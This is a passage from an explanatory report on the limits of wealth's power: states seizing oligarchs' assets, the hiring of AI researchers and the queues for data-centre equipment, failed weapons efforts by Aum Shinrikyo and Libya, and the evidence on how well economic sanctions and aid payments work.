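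Konstantin Strukov lost his gold-mining company in 2025 even though he belonged to the ruling party and Putin had given him a medal. NV's *No one is safe* (2026) cites a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report that seizures had accelerated and that loyalty was no longer enough protection. But NSP's count for the first eight months of 2026 is less than half the monthly rate of 2025, which suggests that seizures had slowed, if the count covers the same kinds of case. Most of the victims so far had weaker ties to the Kremlin than Russia's top tycoons, according to The Straits Times.

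### Ukraine's rival oligarchs

Ukraine had the same capture score as Russia in 1999, but its oligarchs went on competing for power long after Putin had subdued Russia's. They had separate regional bases, television channels and groups of legislators. No president kept control of the police and courts for long, because voters or protesters removed one in 2005, 2010, 2014 and 2019. An oligarch in trouble could therefore support the president's rivals and wait for one of them to take office.

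In 2004 Ukraine's government sold the steelworks Kryvorizhstal for about $800 million to two insiders, one of them the president's son-in-law. After the Orange Revolution brought in a new president, the state took it back and resold it to a foreign company for $4.8 billion. Yet both insiders remained billionaires. *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership* (Polishchuk and Syunyaev, 2014) offers one reason why turnover of rulers can protect owners in countries without strong institutions. Rulers who own businesses and expect to lose office have an interest in making property safe from the next ruler.

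Ihor Kolomoisky came closest to having everything besides money that an oligarch needs for decisive power. He co-owned PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, and an important television channel. In 2014 he became governor of the Dnipropetrovsk region and helped pay for volunteer battalions to fight Russian-backed forces. In March 2015, during a dispute over control of state oil companies, armed men appeared at the companies' offices. President Petro Poroshenko dismissed Kolomoisky as governor, and Kolomoisky yielded.

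The government nationalised PrivatBank in December 2016, after the central bank found a hole of about $5.5 billion in its accounts. Kolomoisky fought this in court with some success. His channel had broadcast the comedy show that made Volodymyr Zelensky famous, and many people expected him to get the bank back when Zelensky became president in 2019. But the IMF would not lend to Ukraine without a law against returning nationalised banks to their former owners, and parliament passed one in 2020.

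Police arrested Kolomoisky in September 2023. Investigators accuse him of organising a scheme in early 2015, while he was governor, in which PrivatBank paid a company he controlled an inflated price to buy back the bank's own bonds, according to UNN's *The HACC Appeals Chamber refused to transfer Kolomoiskyi’s case to another court* (2026). The case involves 9.2 billion hryvnias, part of which allegedly returned to the bank as his own investment. He denies wrongdoing. The security service twice refused to bring him to the anti-corruption court, then brought him there for the first time in November 2026, h.ua's *Коломойський доставлений до ВАКС у справі про 9,2 млрд грн ПриватБанку* (2026) reported. A London court ordered him and his partner to pay the bank more than $3 billion, and judges began hearing their appeal in May 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *London court begins hearing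 former PrivatBank owners' appeal* (2026).

The war weakened other oligarchs too. Russian forces destroyed or captured the Mariupol steelworks of Rinat Akhmetov, Ukraine's richest man. He gave up his television licences in 2022, citing a new law that restricted anyone the state classed as an oligarch. By then the main channels were broadcasting a joint, government-backed news programme, so owning one gave much less political influence. Martial law also let the government take over strategic companies. It postponed elections as well, so the oligarchs lost their usual chance to help replace a president.

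### Jack Ma and Xiao Jianhua

China's government has always kept power over its tycoons. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the shopping company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was preparing to sell shares worth about $34 billion, then the largest listing ever planned. The authorities halted the listing two days before trading was due to start.

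Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021, and in 2023 Ma reduced his share of Ant's votes from more than half to about 6 per cent. The speech probably affected the timing, but regulators also had a serious concern about Ant. It arranged huge numbers of loans while keeping only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, so banks would have suffered most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted.

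Ma kept a large fortune and spent much of the next two years abroad. In February 2025 he sat in the front row when Xi Jinping, China's leader, met business leaders in Beijing and promised to support private companies. This partial return depended on Xi's approval and did not restore his control of Ant.

Xiao Jianhua was a financier who had managed investments for the families of senior Chinese officials. In January 2017, men believed to be Chinese agents took him from a Hong Kong hotel. In 2022 a Shanghai court sentenced him to 13 years in prison for crimes including bribery, and fined his company about $8 billion. His connections may have made him more vulnerable, because he knew a lot about powerful people's wealth.

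### The Ritz-Carlton detentions

In November 2017 the Saudi government of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman began detaining hundreds of wealthy princes, ministers and businessmen at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. It accused them of corruption, and most gave up assets in return for their freedom. The New York Times reported that guards had physically abused some of them and that one had died in custody. The government denied any abuse.

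The attorney general said in January 2018 that the settlements were worth more than 400 billion riyals ($106 billion). The government never published a list of the assets, so outsiders cannot check this figure. In October 2018 the crown prince told Bloomberg that the state had received $35 billion, 40 per cent of it ($14 billion) in cash. The rest was property and shares, which are hard to value and slow to sell. The finance minister later said that the state had collected about 50 billion riyals ($13 billion) in 2018, which is close to the crown prince's cash figure and an eighth of the total the attorney general announced.

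The detentions also had a political purpose. On the first night, the crown prince removed his cousin Prince Miteb as head of the National Guard, the only large armed force the crown prince did not control.

### What confiscation costs the state

Owners who expect to lose their property have less reason to invest in it. After Khodorkovsky's arrest, net private capital outflow from Russia rose to about $9 billion in 2004. Oil production grew by about 9 per cent that year but by less than 3 per cent in 2005, partly because Yukos had stopped expanding. But investors returned as oil prices rose, and in 2006 and 2007 Russia received more than $100 billion in net private capital.

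In China, foreign direct investment fell from $344 billion in 2021 to about $33 billion in 2023 by the official balance-of-payments measure. Pandemic lockdowns, a property crisis and higher American interest rates explain part of the drop, so the figures alone don't show how much investment China lost by humbling Ma. Xi's meeting with business leaders suggests that the government thought private investors needed reassurance. In Saudi Arabia, foreign direct investment fell to $1.4 billion in 2017, mostly before the detentions, and rose to $3.2 billion the next year.

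The economic cost of subduing oligarchs therefore seems bearable, especially for a state with oil to sell. The capture survey suggests that leaving them in charge is expensive too. A ruler may also accept a poorer country in return for safety from rich opponents.

### What decides the outcome

Russia and Ukraine both had unpopular oligarchs with large, immovable assets. The clearest difference was that Putin controlled the police and courts continuously, while Ukraine's presidents kept losing office. In Georgia, by contrast, the party of the billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili controls the police and courts.

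A state has more control over oligarchs whose assets cannot be moved abroad. Gusinsky and Berezovsky could leave Russia, but no owner could take television licences, oil fields or farms out of the country. Money abroad was safer until 2022, when Western governments froze the assets of many Russian tycoons, as well as Russia's central bank reserves. A tycoon could then face sanctions in London for his ties to the Kremlin while remaining vulnerable to it at home.

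Public dislike of oligarchs mainly makes it easier for the state to confiscate their wealth. In a Russian poll of July 2003, 77 per cent of respondents wanted the state to at least partly revise the results of privatisation. Few people protested when Khodorkovsky was arrested that October, and Putin easily won re-election five months later. Yevgeny Prigozhin frightened the Kremlin more than any of these businessmen because he had armed men.

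### How far democracies protect billionaires

Independent courts make it harder for a leader to single out an owner. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them within two months. Rival parties also protect owners, because an owner who has offended one government may only have to hold out until another replaces it. In 2019 Amazon lost a $10 billion Pentagon contract to Microsoft and blamed President Trump's hostility to Jeff Bezos. A judge halted work on the contract, and the Pentagon cancelled it after Trump left office. Amazon later won a share of its replacement.

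Courts can imprison a billionaire who breaks the law, although wealth may soften the punishment. Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung, went to prison twice for bribing South Korea's president. The government paroled him in 2021 and pardoned him the next year, saying the economy needed him, and he kept control of the company.

These protections work much better against a vindictive president than against a majority that wants to tax all the rich. In 1952 West Germany's parliament imposed a levy of half the value of people's assets in 1948, to compensate refugees and others who had lost property in the war. Owners could spread the payments over about 30 years, so most paid out of income and kept their businesses.

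## What money can buy in skilled labour, technology and equipment, and how fast

A billionaire whose fortune is safe from the state may still be unable to get the skilled people and equipment he wants, or may have to wait years for them.

### What Meta's salaries bought

In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered AI researchers some of the highest pay any employees had ever received. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers in April. In June its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a unit named Meta Superintelligence Labs and began recruiting from rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that he kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted.

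Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that a Meta executive told employees a few recruits had received offers of that size, but that the figure was total pay, not a signing bonus. The largest packages were worth up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. For comparison, the median chief executive of a large American company earned $17.1 million in 2024, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Meta also invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, largely to hire its founder, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team.

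The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about ten months after Zuckerberg announced the unit. Staff had spent nine of those months rebuilding Meta's AI from scratch, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked the model behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on an index that combines many tests. Fortune (2026) reported that an updated version in July still trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models on one coding leaderboard. Meta charged much less for it than those companies did for theirs, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

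Meta went from well behind to near the front in under a year, but salaries were only part of the cost. It already owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, and it spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025. A newcomer offering the same salaries would have had far less computing power for its researchers. Meta would also have released some new model without the hiring, and nobody knows how good it would have been.

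High pay did not always attract or keep researchers. At least two of Meta's recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks, Wired reported in August 2025. The researcher Andrew Tulloch reportedly turned down a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion, a figure the company disputed, and joined two months later. Rivals responded by hiring people from Meta and from one another. The bidding raised pay across the industry, but in the short run it could not increase the number of experienced researchers.

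### Knowledge that people carry with them

Companies pay so much for experienced researchers partly because of their tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully pass on in documents. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one.

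The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the nuclear bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated, as the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent. Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". A later government would have to rediscover much of what the designers knew.

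Some evidence suggests that tacit knowledge is not always a major obstacle. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and its experts judged the design credible. But the physicists never had to manufacture anything. Tacit knowledge can also become less of an obstacle over time, as manufacturers build more skill into their machines.

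A rich buyer can hire people who have the knowledge, as Meta did, but also needs an organisation in which they can use it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists money as just one of the things a nuclear programme needs, along with several kinds of specialist and institutions able to manage a large construction project.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had money and scientists. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, including graduates of leading universities. Some estimates put its wealth as high as $1 billion, though these are unreliable. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted chemical and biological weapons that could kill huge numbers of people.

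On 20 March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). An attack in Matsumoto the year before had killed eight. The cult's biological programme was the most extensive that investigators have found outside a government (Bleek, *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*), but it is not known to have killed anyone.

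The cult achieved much less than it intended, partly because of problems that more money would have done little to solve. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews with former insiders, some of them on death row. They found that the cult's strict hierarchy let Asahara start and fund ambitious projects quickly, but also distorted how his followers carried them out and judged the results. He valued loyalty highly, and some of the people in charge lacked experience in the work he gave them. Secrecy limited whom they could ask for help, and police pressure disrupted the programmes even when the police were investigating something else.

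These failures are not very reassuring. Bleek concludes that they did not discourage the cult, and Danzig and colleagues warn that a group that keeps trying may eventually succeed. The cult prepared the Tokyo attack in a few days because its leaders expected a police raid, and with more time it might have killed many more people. It was also a legally registered religion, which made the police slower to investigate it, an advantage that a secret buyer would lack.

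### Libya's purchases from the Khan network

Libya had oil money, the institutions of a state and a willing seller in Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and ran a smuggling network. In 1984 Khan offered Libya centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but the Libyans decided they had neither the people nor the money for the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). They contacted his network again five years later. In the 1990s it agreed to supply almost a whole nuclear weapons programme, including training, according to Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004).

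American officials said Libya paid at least $100 million. Saif Qadhafi, the Libyan leader's son, put the cost of the programme at roughly $40 million, according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Even the higher figure is less than 1 per cent of what Libya earned from oil exports in 2003, so by then money was probably not the main obstacle.

Libya received tons of uranium, hundreds of centrifuges and drawings of a nuclear warhead. It also ordered 10,000 more centrifuges, according to the Taipei Times (2004), but many of the parts never came. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying some of them. Above all, Libya lacked people who could make the equipment work. It never began enriching uranium, and it told international inspectors that it had not tried to assess the warhead drawings. No court will enforce a contract with a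 smuggler, and a buyer without experts can't easily tell whether the seller has delivered everything he promised.

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, partly to escape American sanctions, so nobody can say whether it would have succeeded with another ten years. Pakistan succeeded with similar technology, but it had A. Q. Khan, a large scientific workforce and a government that supported the project for decades.

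### Why even lawful buyers have to wait

Companies with plenty of lawful money were also waiting for equipment in late 2026, largely because so many wanted to build AI data centres at once. Some large gas turbines took more than five years to arrive, and smaller ones 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. The average wait in 2021 had been about two years.

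GE Vernova, one of the main turbine makers, expected to charge about 50 per cent more per kilowatt on 2026 orders than on 2025 orders (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). It shipped 5 gigawatts of equipment in the third quarter and had 122 gigawatts under contract, about six years' output at that rate. In July it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By October it had sold slots for 2032.

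Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity as it enters or leaves the grid, took up to four years to deliver, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). POWER Magazine reported that the average wait in a 2025 survey was 128 weeks and that prices had risen by 77 per cent since 2019. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy said that large new data centres in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

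Chip buyers face similar queues. In October 2025 the South Korean company SK Hynix said that customers had already booked all the memory it would make in 2026. The research firm TrendForce then forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by more than half in the first quarter of 2026. AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins them to their memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this work. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the chip designer Nvidia had booked about 60 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity for 2026, leaving newcomers to compete with other buyers for the rest.

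A higher bid can help one buyer without adding to the supply. Suppose a factory makes 10 turbines a year and has orders for 50, so a new customer would wait about five years. If he pays enough to go first, he gets his turbine in about five weeks, and the 50 earlier orders are each delayed by about five weeks. But the factory may refuse, because it hopes to keep selling to its existing customers for decades.

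At first, higher prices mostly increase manufacturers' profits. As demand for transformers exceeded capacity, manufacturers' margins on power transformers rose fourfold, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*.

Those profits eventually attract more production. Mitsubishi plans to double its turbine manufacturing capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*), and the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by half, but only by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Wood Mackenzie expected turbine waits to start falling by 2027. But Siemens Energy told investors that high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod,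 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*), so new factories may not end the queues soon.

### How xAI built a data centre in months

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, avoided most of these queues in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 it took over an empty appliance factory and, by its own account, had a computer with 100,000 Nvidia chips running there in 122 days. Others had told the company to expect 24 months. It doubled the number of chips in another 92 days. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for the larger version cost about $7 billion.

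The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in portable gas turbines. Environmental campaigners published aerial photographs in April 2025 that showed 35 of them, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The company did not yet have an air permit for any of them. County officials said temporary turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days, and in July 2025 they issued a permit for 15. By then the NAACP had announced plans to sue over pollution near mostly Black neighbourhoods. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear that portable turbines of this kind do need permits, which makes it harder for future buyers to get power quickly this way.

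xAI's Memphis project shows that a rich buyer can move much faster than the usual waiting times suggest. But xAI used things that already existed, including a building, rented turbines and chips. It also had help that a buyer without Musk's connections would not have had. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had asked Nvidia to send his other companies thousands of chips originally meant for Tesla. City leaders also wanted the project.

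### A timeline for $10 billion

Suppose a buyer has $10 billion and no existing suppliers, and wants his own AI data centre. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that each gigawatt of data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At the lower figure, $9 billion pays for 180 megawatts. A gas plant of that size would cost about $540 million at the recent price of about $3,000 per kilowatt. That leaves about $460 million for staff and everything else.

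The buyer could order new equipment or look for existing equipment, as xAI did. The waits below for new turbines and transformers match those buyers have recently faced, and the other figures are rough assumptions.

| Step | New equipment | Existing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 12–18 months | 3–6 months |
| Small gas turbines | 18–36 months | 3–6 months, rented |
| Large transformers | 30–48 months | 6–12 months, second-hand |
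| Chips and memory | 9–12 months | 9–12 months |
| Installation and testing, after the rest | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 36–54 months | 15–18 months |

The first four steps can happen at the same time, so the total time is the longest of them plus installation. With new equipment, the transformers take longest, although they are a tiny part of the budget, so doubling the spending on chips would not bring the opening forward. With existing equipment, the chips take longest, and the buyer has to find someone willing to rent him turbines when many others want them.

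The buyer would then have a data centre but no finished AI model. Meta took about ten months to produce one with its equipment already in place. He could save time by hiring researchers early and renting computing power for them. At an assumed $4 an hour for each chip, $1 billion rents about 28,500 chips for a year. But the cloud company would ask who he was, and could cut him off.

Buying a whole company might be faster (Musk bought Twitter in six months), but $10 billion is far too little to buy any leading AI developer.

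If a buyer with stolen money has a 5 per cent risk of losing it each month, his chance of still having it is about 40 per cent after the 18 months it may take to get existing equipment, and about 6 per cent after the 54 months it may take to get new equipment.

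## How often states achieve political goals with economic pressure and payments

Governments can spend far more than any private buyer. The United States federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, roughly eight times Elon Musk's net worth. Unlike a billionaire, it can also forbid banks and companies from doing business with a foreign country.

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that one government, the sender, uses to change the behaviour of another, the target. About 20 sets of sanctions were in force in 1960 and 170 in 2014 (Hufbauer and Jung, 2020, *What's new in economic sanctions?*). Some of the harshest sanctions cut people off from the dollar. According to Brookings (2024), all dollar transactions go through American banks, which reject any payment involving someone on the US government's blacklist because they risk large fines.

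### How researchers score success

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known study of whether sanctions work. It covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and counts them as 204 because some had several targets, goals or phases. The researchers scored each of the 204 from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much sanctions contributed to that. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

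A success needs at least a 3 on both scales, since 4 × 2 is only 8. A score of 9 means that the sender achieved part of its goal and that sanctions contributed substantially.

| Sender's goal | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
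| Weakening the target's armed forces | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change, such as giving up territory | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Judged on the first mark alone, 54 per cent of outcomes were good for the sender. So in about a fifth of all cases, the sender got at least part of what it wanted, but the researchers attributed this mainly to something else, such as military force.

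### Pape's five cases

The political scientist Robert Pape thought the researchers still gave sanctions far too much credit. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of the study. He accepted a success only if the target gave in to a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and nothing else explained the result better.

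Pape found that sanctions had succeeded in only five of the 40 cases. He attributed 18 outcomes to force, including invasions, guerrilla wars and coups. In eight cases he found no meaningful concession, six were commercial disputes, and three were unclear. Most of the five successes were small. The Soviet Union freed six Britons it had accused of spying, Canada kept its embassy in Tel Aviv instead of moving it to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed not to release three murderers. In the other two, South Korea decided not to buy a nuclear reprocessing plant, and Nepal promised to consult India on defence after India had partly closed their border.

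Five successes in 115 cases is about 4 per cent. But Pape checked the claimed successes much more closely than the claimed failures, so his review was likely to lower the success rate and unlikely to find successes the researchers had missed.

Whether the Suez crisis of 1956 counts as a success for economic pressure depends on a judgement about why Britain and France stopped fighting. Their troops landed in Egypt on 5 November, after Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal. The next day the United States refused Britain the dollar credits it needed to buy oil, and Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire. Hufbauer's team counted the case as a success. Pape attributes the ceasefire to the Soviet Union, which had sent Britain a letter on 5 November hinting at a rocket attack.

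Pape's main evidence is a secret telegram that the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, sent to President Eisenhower on 7 November. In it, Eden attributed the decision to the danger of a major war with the Soviet Union and did not mention American economic pressure. Pape also disputes the memoirs of Harold Macmillan, then Britain's finance minister. Macmillan claimed he told the cabinet on 6 November that the country had lost $280 million of its reserves in a week, but Treasury records show a loss of $85 million.

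The telegram is weaker evidence than it looks, because Eden wanted Eisenhower's help and had good reason to emphasize their common enemy. Pape also accepts that the United States later blocked Britain's access to IMF money to make it withdraw its remaining troops faster. So the Soviet threat may explain the ceasefire better than it explains the speed of the withdrawal.

If the outcome at Suez scores 4 and the contribution of American pressure scores 3, the two multiplied give 12 and the case counts as a success. Lowering the contribution score to 2 would reduce the total to 8 and make the case a failure. If similar one-point changes removed 20 of the 70 successes in the later edition, the overall success rate would fall from 34 to 25 per cent.

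Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that the study assessed whether sanctions had contributed to a result, not whether they had caused it. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The study was also defended in Cato Unbound, an online debating forum, on the grounds that total victory is rare in diplomacy, so partial achievement is a fair standard.

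Pape's low figure is the better guide to what economic pressure achieves by itself, and the higher figure to how often it helps a government that also has diplomats, allies and an army. Under the conditional view, money should give help of this kind.

### Threats that never become sanctions

Both figures may understate the power of economic pressure, because a successful threat makes sanctions unnecessary. Suppose states threaten 100 governments with sanctions and 40 give in at once. The states then impose sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those give in. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25 per cent, although economic pressure had worked in 55 of the 100 disputes.

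The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) project tries to correct for this. Its 2014 version, by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi, lists 1,412 episodes between 1945 and 2005, including threats that the sender never carried out. Targets conceded more often to threats alone than to imposed sanctions. But many of these episodes were trade disputes, which Pape would exclude, and governments may avoid making threats they expect to fail. The record is also probably missing private threats that worked.

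Sanctions may deter other countries too. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Ioana Petrescu of sanctions on countries involved in military conflicts. Petrescu estimated that the sanctions made the target, and countries with similar forces or in the same region, 9 to 12 per cent less likely to join a different conflict within five years.

### Why small demands succeed more often

A target has reason to give in when it would lose more by defying the sender than by complying. A government loses little by releasing a prisoner, so even mild sanctions may be enough. But a dictator who gives up power may lose his wealth, his freedom and his life, and he can make other people bear most of the harm from defiance. Pape notes that sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia reduced black incomes while white living standards rose.

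The evidence on regime change is therefore weaker than the table suggests. The earlier edition counted 11 successes in destabilising governments, none of which is among Pape's five. He attributes most of them to coups, invasions or guerrillas. For example, a US-sponsored coup removed Iran's elected prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, in 1953 after a British-led oil boycott had failed to move him.

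Researchers disagree about whether sanctions succeed more often when they do more economic damage. Hufbauer and colleagues found that the cost to the target was one of the more reliable predictors of success. Pape found no significant relationship, but with only five clear successes he could easily have missed one. His most striking example is Iraq. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait within one or two years. An American-led army drove Iraqi forces out within months, so the forecast was never tested. The sanctions continued and cost Iraq about 48 per cent of its national income for more than five years, but they did not remove Saddam Hussein from power.

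Sanctions also work better against friendly countries, which have more trade and goodwill to lose. Hufbauer and colleagues found a success rate of 46 per cent when relations had been cordial and 19 per cent when they had been hostile. No attempt to make a hostile country stop a military adventure or accept some other major change succeeded, although there were few such attempts.

Russia fits this pattern. Western governments threatened severe sanctions if it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but President Putin invaded anyway. They then froze Russia's reserves, banned exports of advanced technology to it and tried to cap the price of its oil. By official figures, the Russian economy shrank by just over 1 per cent in 2022 and grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years, largely because of military spending. China and India bought much of the oil that Europe no longer wanted.

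The pressure had more effect later. Russian growth slowed to about 1 per cent in 2025, and the government's oil and gas income fell by about a quarter, partly because world prices had fallen. That October the United States blacklisted Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. But Russia was still fighting in November 2026.

In *Back & Forth 3*, Kumleben argues that sanctions fail to deter aggressors and don't work without the support of partner countries, while Luck and Palazzi defend them. Sanctions failed if the goal was to make Russia withdraw. They may have done better at making its war more expensive, but nobody knows how many more weapons Russia would have built without them.

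### Paying governments to agree

States also offer money. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59 per cent when it took one of the ten two-year seats on the United Nations Security Council, and fell back when it left. The increase averaged about $16 million a year, and about $45 million in years when the council's decisions mattered most.

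Need is unlikely to explain the extra aid, because a country does not suddenly become poorer when it wins a seat. But Kuziemko and Werker measured what the United States paid, not how many votes the money changed, and some members would have voted with the United States without the extra aid.

Some governments have refused to do what a richer state wanted, even when refusing cost them aid. In November 1990 Yemen voted against letting an American-led coalition use force against Iraq. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that this would be his most expensive vote, and the United States cut its aid. In 2003 Washington offered Turkey about $6 billion in grants, along with much larger loans, if American troops could invade Iraq from Turkish territory. Most Turks opposed the war, and parliament narrowly failed to approve the plan.

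China also rewards governments that agree with it. In *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (2018), Axel Dreher and colleagues found that China tended to give aid on generous terms to African countries that voted with it at the United Nations. Political alignment mattered much less for loans on commercial terms. This does not show that the aid changed any votes, since China may prefer to help countries that already agree with it.

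Diplomatic recognition is clearer evidence, because a government has to choose between China and Taiwan. Costa Rica switched to China in 2007, and documents published the next year showed that China had agreed to buy $300 million of its bonds as part of the deal. Honduras switched in 2023 after asking Taiwan for much more aid. But a government can reconsider such a decision when it gets a better offer or a new leader. Nasry Asfura, who won Honduras's presidential election in 2025, had promised to switch back to Taiwan.

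### Whether a scarce good works better than money

Control of a scarce good might give a state more power than cash of the same value, because someone who turns down a state's money can usually find more elsewhere, while a factory may have only one supplier of an essential part.

In 1973, Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands to make them change their policies towards Israel. Hufbauer's team counted the embargo as a success, but Pape counted it as a failure because neither country gave in and the producers ended it. Traders could send other countries' oil to the two targets, so the shortage spread across the world. The price of oil roughly quadrupled, which made the producers much richer, but they did not get the policies they had demanded.

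China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, notably in magnets for electric motors and missiles. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it began to require export licences for seven of the metals. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford briefly closed a factory in Chicago.

In October China announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. At the end of the month China suspended the new controls until November 2026. In return the United States cut one of its tariffs from 20 to 10 per cent and suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

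The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth metals and compounds in 2024. China could not have bought the US concessions for that amount, so its leverage came from the scarcity of rare earths, not the value of the trade. But China also made concessions, and the dispute was about trade.

China had less success on a question of national security. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response. China demanded that she withdraw the remark, and in January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses, which can include rare earths. She refused, and her party won a large majority in an election the next month. Withholding even a scarce good seems to work better when the demand is modest.

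Using this kind of power also tends to weaken it. After China appeared to hold back rare earths in a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer, and China's share of Japan's supply fell from about 90 to 60 per cent. In 2025 the American defence department bought a $400 million stake in the country's main rare-earth miner and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so a supplier may keep its advantage long enough to win a particular dispute.

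### How far this applies to private fortunes

A private person usually has less economic power over a state than another state does. Musk can stop only his own companies from trading with a country, and he has no army to back his threats. Hufbauer and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the cases in which sanctions helped to weaken a target's armed forces also involved military or covert action. A government under pressure from a billionaire can seize whatever he owns within its borders, while a government facing American sanctions has much less it can seize.

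Payments are easier for a private person to copy, since $45 million is a small sum for a billionaire. But a state can describe its payment as aid and announce it. A private payment to a foreign official for a vote would usually be a bribe and would risk exposure, as FirstEnergy's secret payments did in Ohio.

Private owners come closest to the power of states when they control something scarce. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Musk to extend Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to the waters around Crimea so that its sea drones could attack Russian ships. He refused, saying he did not want SpaceX to take part in a major escalation of the war. He did not have to pay anyone to stop the operation, and Ukraine could not quickly buy an equivalent service elsewhere. But his refusal blocked only that operation, and Ukraine later attacked the Russian fleet by other means.

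## Whether owning most of the economy's capital amounts to control of society

Musk could refuse Ukraine's request because he controls SpaceX. Most people who own part of a company have no such say in what it does. Capital here means the things used in production, such as factories, machines and data centres, together with the money and shares that give someone a claim on them. Some writers expect ownership of capital to become the main source of power once AI can do most human work.

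### Owning a firm and controlling it

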